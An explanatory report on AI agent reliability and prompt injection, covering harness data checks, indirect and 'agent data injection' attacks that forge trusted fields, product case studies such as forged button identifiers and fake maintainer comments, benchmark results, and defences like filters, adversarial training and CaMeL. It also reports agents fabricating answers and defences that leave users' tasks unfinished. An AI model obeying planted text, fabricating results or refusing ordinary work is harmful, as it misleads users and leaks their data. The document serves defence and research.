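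Automatic retries raised Llama's pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. On stale data, it passed 4 in 10 with no repair and 3 or 4 in 10 with every repair tried, including all of them combined. Retries don't help with stale data because an outdated value, such as an old census figure, doesn't trigger an error.

The gain from retries is probably inflated. Retries also raised the pass rate in scenarios with refused permissions from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, which suggests that the refusal lasted for only one call. A real refusal would normally persist. The stale-data result is also uncertain, because the study used ten scenarios per fault and tested repairs on only one model. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

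### Checks on the data itself

A check can catch an answer computed from incomplete data only if it compares the data with something outside it. If the harness queries the database for the number of March rows and gets 2,000, it can reject a result with 500. A timestamp exposes an old figure if someone has set a maximum age. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. The sender and receiver each compute it, and the codes will almost certainly differ if part of the file was lost or altered in between. But the codes will still match if the file was already incomplete when the sender computed the checksum, and a row count won't catch a wrong price in a complete table.

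Dip and colleagues built checks like these into a harness. Suppose an agent asks a sales database how many March sales came from the north. The harness sends two more queries and tests whether

northern sales + all other sales = total sales

If 600 of 2,000 total sales came from the north, the other regions should account for the remaining 1,400. A service that ignores the region would return 2,000 for the north, and the regional figures would then add up to more than the total. The harness can detect the fault from this mismatch, without having the correct figure for the north.

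Such faults occur in real services. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 returned a wrong but normal-looking result for at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. The researchers could check 14 of the databases for missing records, and six of those returned fewer records than requested without an error.

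What the harness does after finding a fault matters as much as the check. These are averages for seven open models:

| Harness response | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Attach a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the result | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Most of the agents that received a warning still reported the count. Allowing agents to decline to give a number helped some models greatly and others little, with rates of wrong answers ranging from zero to 59%. Withholding the failed result worked for every model. Among three leading models, a warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with a warning. Withholding the result left all three with at most 1.4% wrong.

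These agents mostly stopped giving wrong answers by not answering, and their share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of requests met a fault, the harness would answer 67% of requests and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an agent without the check would answer 90% and get 24.6% of them wrong. The harness is clearly better for an agent that issues refunds, but someone doing rough research might prefer more answers.

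The check also misses consistent faults. For example, if a service counts "northeast" as "north" in every query, its numbers still add up. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a model, withholding reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness recalculate the failed count by another route. This produced more correct answers, but 49 of the repairs were wrong and were labeled as verified by the harness.

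A simpler check can sometimes work as well as a full set of checks. On nine public databases, agents whose instructions contained one wrong filter name gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time. Rejecting any request that used a name missing from the database's published list reduced this to 21.0%, and the full set of checks did no better. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because the rejection was an ordinary error message, which the agents could respond to by fixing the request.

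Four agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data. A monitor that checked their answers against the tool outputs lowered that rate to 32.1%. Across all nine types of fault, the monitor lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%.

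## How prompt injection changes what an agent does

An attacker can also plant bad data by putting a prompt injection in any email, web page or product review that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly and controls neither the harness nor the user's request.

### Instructions and data in one stream

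An agent's context is a single sequence of tokens that contains both instructions and tool results. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than the contents of a file. But the markers and training only change the model's predictions of what comes next, and nothing in the model enforces a rule about which text to treat as instructions.

A database can enforce such a rule. When a program passes a customer's name to a database separately from the command, the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model processes a planted sentence the same way as the manager's request, and has to infer from wording, position and context which to act on.

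Training models to ignore every instruction they find in data would make agents much less useful, because a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list in an email or follow the installation steps on a web page. Whether the agent should follow an instruction in data depends on what the user wants and who wrote the text, but an attacker can write instructions that seem to fit the user's request and to come from someone the user trusts.

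A planted instruction can cause harm only through the permissions the agent already has for legitimate work. If the sales agent can read files but can't send email, text in a comment cell can't make it email the customer list.

### Three effects on the result

If an attacker has edited a comment cell in the March sales table, the agent may pursue the attacker's goal and send the customer list to an outside address, whether or not it also reports the correct total.

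The agent may instead do the manager's task with falsified data. If the text in the cell looks like extra rows of the table, the agent may add them to the real ones and report an inflated total. A defence that looks for planted instructions would miss this attack because the text contains none.

The agent may also leave the task unfinished, either because it notices something suspicious and stops or because a filter discards the file before the model reads it. The customer list is safe, but the manager doesn't get the total. This is a poor outcome if it happens often, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work can cause it with text that is easy to recognise as an attack.

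### Counting successful attacks and finished tasks

Researchers therefore use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes correctly while an attack is present. Here are invented results for two agents, each with 100 attacked tasks:

| Outcome | Agent C | Agent D |
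|---|---|---|
| Task correct, attack fails | 68 | 17 |
| Task correct, attack succeeds | 12 | 0 |
| Task wrong or unfinished, attack succeeds | 8 | 2 |
| Task wrong or unfinished, attack fails | 12 | 81 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Utility under attack | 80% | 17% |

Agent D's attack success rate is a tenth of Agent C's, mostly because Agent D leaves tasks undone, so that rate alone is misleading. Agent C's 80% task success rate is misleading too, because an attack also succeeded in 12 of the 80 tasks it completed correctly.

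Agent D has a real counterpart. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. An agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B finished 61.86% of its users' tasks with no detector and no attack, but only 16.19% with PromptGuard under one attack.

An attack success rate also depends as much on the attacker as on the agent. In the same research, two automated attack tools targeted Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 68.75% of them and the other on 33.39%. A low rate may mean a robust agent or a weak attack, so it means little unless the tester says how the attacks were made. Fixed attacks use the same text against every agent, while adaptive attacks change repeatedly in response to the particular defence, as a determined criminal's would.

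### The usual test bed

Many studies measure both rates on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces whose original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The agent has tools for office work (email, calendar and cloud storage), banking, travel booking or the chat program Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email.

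After the run, ordinary code checks in the simulated world whether the money moved or the email went out, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgment. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a direct request from the user. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, a failed attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

The paper that introduced the benchmark describes its first attacks and defences as relatively simple. The attacks have also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them. Recent models resist most of the standard attacks, and researchers have turned to injections that contain no instructions.

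### Forged data instead of smuggled commands

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the data an agent reads into two parts. The tool itself produces the trusted data, such as the sender's address on an email or the name of the tool that ran, and the agent has good reason to rely on it. The rest, such as the body of the email, may come from anyone.

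Let I be the agent's instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker can only add A to U. The two kinds of attack differ in how the model then behaves:

instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

An agent treats the attacker's text almost as part of its instructions under instruction injection, and almost as factual data returned by a reliable tool under agent data injection. It continues with the user's task throughout.

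The attack works because tools use punctuation to mark where each record or field in their data begins and ends. An attacker writes text containing similar punctuation, which can make one email look like two from different senders. Ordinary software follows strict rules and reads the imitation as plain text, but a language model interprets punctuation by what it most likely means, and often treats the imitation as real. In tests on GPT-5.2, attacks on structured records succeeded in 36–43% of attempts even with punctuation that a strict program would reject.

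Choi and colleagues built three attacks against products that people use. The first forges a button's identifier. A web agent receives a summary of the page that numbers each element, and it clicks a button by giving its number. The attacker posts a product review containing a fake entry for a harmless button, with the number of the "Buy Now" button. An agent that tries to click the harmless button to read more reviews places an order instead. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that the attacker can't predict.

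Another attack makes the attacker's text look as if someone the agent trusts wrote it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion, and to trust nobody else. The attacker posts a comment that seems to contain a second comment, written by a maintainer, with a command to run. The agent treats the command as the maintainer's fix and runs it, in keeping with the developer's instructions.

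In the last attack, a contributor submits a code change with a description that imitates the record of a review the agent has already completed. The agent treats the review as done, judges the change by the harmless code in the fake record, and merges the actual malicious code without opening it. Both coding attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

These product tests show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work. For that, Choi and colleagues gave six models 157 test cases with simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The attacks were fixed, and these are the success rates without any added defence:

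| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Attacks on structured records worked better when the forgery was coherent. Those that inserted a complete fake record succeeded 31–43% of the time, compared with 12–20% for those that inserted stray fields.

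Choi and colleagues then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, with no defence beyond the model's own training. Of the benchmark's 935 instruction injections, which smuggle in commands, 0.2% succeeded, or about two. Of 108 new data injections, which insert forged data, 49.1% succeeded. Most of the defences the researchers added were much less effective against data injections than against instruction injections.

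The contrast exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because GPT-5.2's developers could have trained it against AgentDojo's well-known instruction injections, while nobody had seen the new attacks. The 49.1% may fall once developers train on forged data too. The successful attacks also vary in seriousness, and some only produce a wrong answer, such as a total that includes a fake transaction, rather than a harmful action. Still, the result shows that resistance to injected instructions doesn't carry over to forged data.

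An attacker has to know the format of the data the agent receives. Anyone can find it by reading the code of an open-source tool or by running a product on their own machine and watching what it does. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to learn, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal theirs. All three companies confirmed that the attack is valid, and Choi said nobody had told the team about a fix. There was no public report of criminals using the attack.

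### Why asking for approval helped little

Most of these products ask the user for confirmation before a risky action. Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked, but its message mentioned only a click on an element, without identifying the element or the reason for the click. A user would have seen the same message before a purchase as before a harmless click.

The coding agents gave more information, showing both the command and their reasoning for it, but that reasoning relied on the forged facts. They gave a plausible explanation, either that the maintainer had recommended the command or that the code had passed review. A developer could discover the forgery by opening the discussion or the code change outside the agent, but if they had to do that for every step, they might as well do the review without the agent.

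Approval helps when the agent proposes something the user would recognise as wrong, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger, but it helps much less when the action fits the task and only the information behind it is false.

### How a small rate grows

Even if an agent resists most attempts, an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for retrying a failed tool.

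The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, against strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which we can compare with the formula:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, because the attempts aren't independent, as an agent is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. If it were immune in 40% of them and equally vulnerable in the rest, the same 4.7% average would lead to about 33% after ten attempts and 60% after a hundred, close to the measured rates. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but in any such mix, attacks tend to succeed early in the easy scenarios, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts.

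Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same flattening. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests), reports that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt, but it was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so the success rate against one model can vary greatly with its environment.

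Attempts can also lose their independence when an attacker learns from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. Help Net Security reports on small models trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks worked on fewer than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the researchers chose 40 on which simple attacks could already succeed against an unprotected model.

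An attacker may also target many agents instead of attacking one repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read the same web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying the instructions planted there, 20 will obey on average. This average holds even if the outcomes are not independent.

### Where current models stand

Gray Swan uses public competitions to collect attacks that people write to break models. It then tests models on a fixed selection of these attacks. A common measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

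Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on this benchmark, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks. Gray Swan publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its highest and lowest rates.

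| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
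| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates seven points apart, so the conditions must have differed, perhaps in the attacks, the safeguards or the version of the model. Small gaps between models from different sources, such as the 0.3 points between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking them. The gap between these two models and Nemotron is too large to be explained by different conditions. iAfrica also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models in the tracker, and that models with public weights were generally more vulnerable.

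For a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% against Claude Opus 5, down from 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

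OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. OpenAI measures this rate per query, not over repeated attempts. It also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the test probably resembles the training. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, while Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. The two tests differ in many ways, but Gray Swan's attacks seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's.

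The smaller GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both models' scores use the same scale, attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra, although both are in the same family.

The models ranked similarly in another of OpenAI's tests. While doing a browsing task, an agent could find a simulated message board that already contained instructions to take forbidden actions, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Among runs in which the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none.

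Companies that sell security software have reasons to emphasise attacks that still work. PromptArmor claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had successes against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5%. But the developers don't claim to have solved the problem. Google says in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* that no detector catches every attempt, and The Decoder reports OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

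Most of these scores come from attacks that try to redirect the agent with instructions. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's planted instructions but accepted about half of the planted facts, so an operator can't assume that a model with a 2% attack success rate resists forged senders equally well.

### Attacks on products in use

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. According to The Hacker News, an outsider could get the assistant to leak internal files by sending an employee an email with a hidden instruction. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there were no reports that anyone had exploited it.

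EchoLeak is evidence that attackers can use prompt injection to steal data from a widely used product, but it does not show that criminals were doing so. A month earlier, the security company Invariant Labs had shown that a public comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could lead an agent to read a private project and leak its contents.

Malicious tools offer more direct evidence of intent. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers the company flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which a tool's description or output carries the attack. So did 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a kind of job. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained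 instructions to send data out.

These percentages show that people publish malicious tools, but they cover only components that had already looked suspicious, so an operator can't use them to estimate how likely a randomly chosen tool is to be malicious. A malicious tool is worse than a malicious email because its description enters the agent's context every time the agent runs.

### Planted documents and memories

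Many agents use stored text that persists across tasks. One example is a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the harness picks the passages most relevant to a request and adds them to the context. An attacker who gets one document into the store can reach every user whose question matches it, without knowing who they are or when they will ask.

Some agents also keep a memory, notes that they write during one task and read in later ones. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads a forged email about a supplier's new bank account and saves the account number as a fact about the supplier. Next month it finds the number in its notes, without the email it came from. An attacker using data injection has to forge trusted data, but here the agent itself has turned a stranger's text into trusted data. Compaction can have the same effect within one long run if a summary keeps a claim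 but drops its source.

A test that gives the agent a clean start for every task counts such an attack once, however many later tasks it affects. If a planted note has a 0.5% chance of causing harm each time the agent reads it, and the agent reads it once in each of 200 later tasks, it will cause one harmful result on average. Deleting the original email doesn't help. The operator has to find every note and summary the agent derived from it, which is possible only if the harness recorded where each one came from.

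Attacks that forged data in tool results achieved the attacker's goal 49.1% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2. Adding unpredictable tags to the names of data fields reduced this to 28.7%.

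## Defences against prompt injection and what they cost

Unpredictable tags make forged data easier for a model to recognise, but they work only if the model notices the forgery. Other defences remove suspicious text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore planted instructions, or restrict what the agent can do after reading them. Any of these defences can stop an attack but leave the user's task unfinished.

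### Filters

A filter is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known injections. The harness passes each tool result through the filter before the agent sees it, and discards any result that the filter flags. One comment cell containing an injection can therefore prevent the agent from seeing any of the 2,000 rows in the March sales table.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter PromptGuard on an agent running Qwen3-4B. Against ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers between parts of the agent's context, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. But it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent finished under this attack from 31.9% to 16.19%. Without an attack, the agent finished 63.9% of tasks with PromptGuard and 61.9% without it, so a test on clean data would have missed the problem. PromptGuard was also much less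 effective against another standard attack, which succeeded 31.2% of the time.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of clean tasks finished by a quarter to a half on every model tested. In tests of PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues saw no such loss. The two teams used different models and different parts of AgentDojo. The loss probably depends on how often ordinary data contains text that looks like an instruction, so an operator has to measure it on the data the agent will read.

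MELON looks for injections by running the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON flags it. On Qwen3-4B, this reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.9%, but the agent also finished fewer clean tasks (54.6%, down from 61.9%). The second run also takes extra time. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences added computation.

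Software can also check the agent's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets embedded in a model's instructions, using more than 20,000 attacks that evolved over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code suits this job because the operator knows which secrets to look for, but it can't check in the same way whether a sales total is right.

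### Training against attacks

Developers also attack a model in a test environment, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to finish the user's task despite them. In a study by He and colleagues, tools that found more successful attacks often didn't provide better training data.

The researchers compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on about twice as many practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection, using two methods. One had the model imitate recorded correct runs, and the other used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful runs.

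They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that had played no part in the training. One was fixed, and the other two kept rewriting their text for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
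| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But each task is worth 2.5 points, so the gap is eight tasks in the first row and only one or two in the others. Even the largest gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, is borderline significant in a simple test. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence weaker.

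He et al. think the attack tools kept reusing a few techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets as much reward for reusing the trick as for finding a new one. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to changes in wording. RL-Hammer could pass its own variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

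To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a short list of techniques, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained ChatInject's attacks. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen as its collection of successful attacks grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early. This fits the explanation, although nobody has checked the scores against human judgment.

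PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, gives the attack tool an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = success (0 or 1) × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

If known techniques explain a successful attack with a score of 0.9, the attack earns 0.1; if the score is 0.2, it earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, even if it is original. Training on the attacks found this way lowered the attack success rates in the four setups to 20.0%, 2.5%, 10.0% and 5.0%, in the order of the table. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

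### Keeping the agent useful after training

Training against attacks can make an agent worse at ordinary work. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of clean tasks that Llama finished from 40.2% to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but it gave one reward for the whole run, so an agent that ignored the planted instruction and then gave up on the user's task received a reward of zero, the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

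PIPETTE adds two checks to the agent's reasoning before each action. The agent considers whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. PIPETTE also rewards individual tokens during training. For each token the agent writes, the software calculates how likely the token would have been if someone had told the agent to ignore the planted text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

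token reward = log(probability when told to ignore ÷ probability when told to obey)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the agent resists the attacker and 0.2 when it obeys, its reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, before some scaling. A token that is more likely when the agent obeys gets a negative reward. Because each token gets its own reward, the agent can learn which part of a run went wrong.

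After training with the full method, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of 97 clean tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before training. A difference of three tasks is better evidence that the training did no harm than that it helped. Under ChatInject, the trained agent finished 58.1% of its users' tasks, and the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time. An agent trained with reinforcement learning on the outcome alone finished 45.5% of its users' tasks under the same attack. Adding the two checks raised this to 56.9%, and adding the token rewards raised it to 58.1%.

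He and colleagues tested the full method against adaptive attacks on three other models. These are the results for the stronger of the two attacks, on the same 40 tasks:

| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The protection had a small cost for Qwen3.6-27B, which finished 90.0% of its users' tasks under this attack, down from 97.5%.

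The 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks. The models were also small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the adaptive attacks had only 4 billion. The practice tasks came from an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of its tools, which may have made the test easier for the trained agents.

### How defences fare when the attacker adapts

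Attack success rates can rise sharply when the attacker is stronger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose a suitable search method that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack text. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

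Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text with special tokens, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PromptGuard failed more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

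These rates show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

One of the two adaptive attacks in the PIPETTE study uses their search method, but it succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of tasks, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The tasks differed, and perhaps the model versions did too, but the study's small attacking model probably explains much of the gap. PIPETTE's 10% may therefore rise against a better-equipped attacker, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

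Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against an attacker with far fewer advantages. The attacker didn't know which defence was in use, saw only how often each attack succeeded, and revised its text six times with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Against DataFilter, which tries to delete planted instructions and keep the rest of the text, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adaptive ones. With the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%.

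The attacks worked best when the user's request left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". PIGuard failed on 54.2% of these requests, compared with 17.3% of requests that specified everything. A filter like PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction, but on a to-do list the attacker's item can look like all the others. Users can reduce this risk without any trade-off by naming the action they want.

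*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that leading models are still vulnerable to injections written by groups of agents that share their findings as they search. More capable models seem to coordinate better this way, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask how many distinct attack techniques the vendors tested and how the agent fared against hundreds of attempts, instead of how many attacks the vendors collected.

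### Separating the plan from the data

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead limits what an attack can do if it fools a model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total the March sales and email the result to the finance director:

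1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the table. It writes a short program that reads the table, adds up the amounts and emails the total to the director.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the table in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding the amounts in a badly formatted column, a second model does it. This model has no access to tools that act.
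4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data in the call came from and whether the operator's rules allow it.

A planted instruction to email the customer list may corrupt the second model's output, but that model can't send email, and the program has no step that reads the customer list. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new action. The guarantee depends on the interpreter rather than on a model's judgment, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. However, the interpreter can miss some indirect ways in which one value depends on another.

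CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the total is right. If an attacker puts fake rows in the table, the program will add them up with the rest. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that even with the models separated, an attacker can still change the data in an otherwise correct tool call, which is why CaMeL also needs the checks in the fourth step. A rule can stop private data from going to an address that came from the table, but it won't stop an inflated total from going to the right director.

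The separation can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied text from its data into a request to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted instructions. When the researchers required agents to send such data separately from their requests, no attack succeeded. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

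### Tasks that a fixed plan can't do

CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before the data is read, so it can't carry out a to-do list whose contents it doesn't know. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a configuration file. In tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks worked best on these open-ended requests, so part of the defences' protection comes from not carrying out the riskiest tasks.

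Planning is also harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because each click can have many outcomes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that one version's plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

A fixed plan can make an agent less able to cope with faults. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent confined to its plan may repeat the same failing call and never complete the task. An agent without a fixed plan could switch to another tool, which is often how agents recover from permanent faults. The plan can include a few alternatives, but it can't cover every error.

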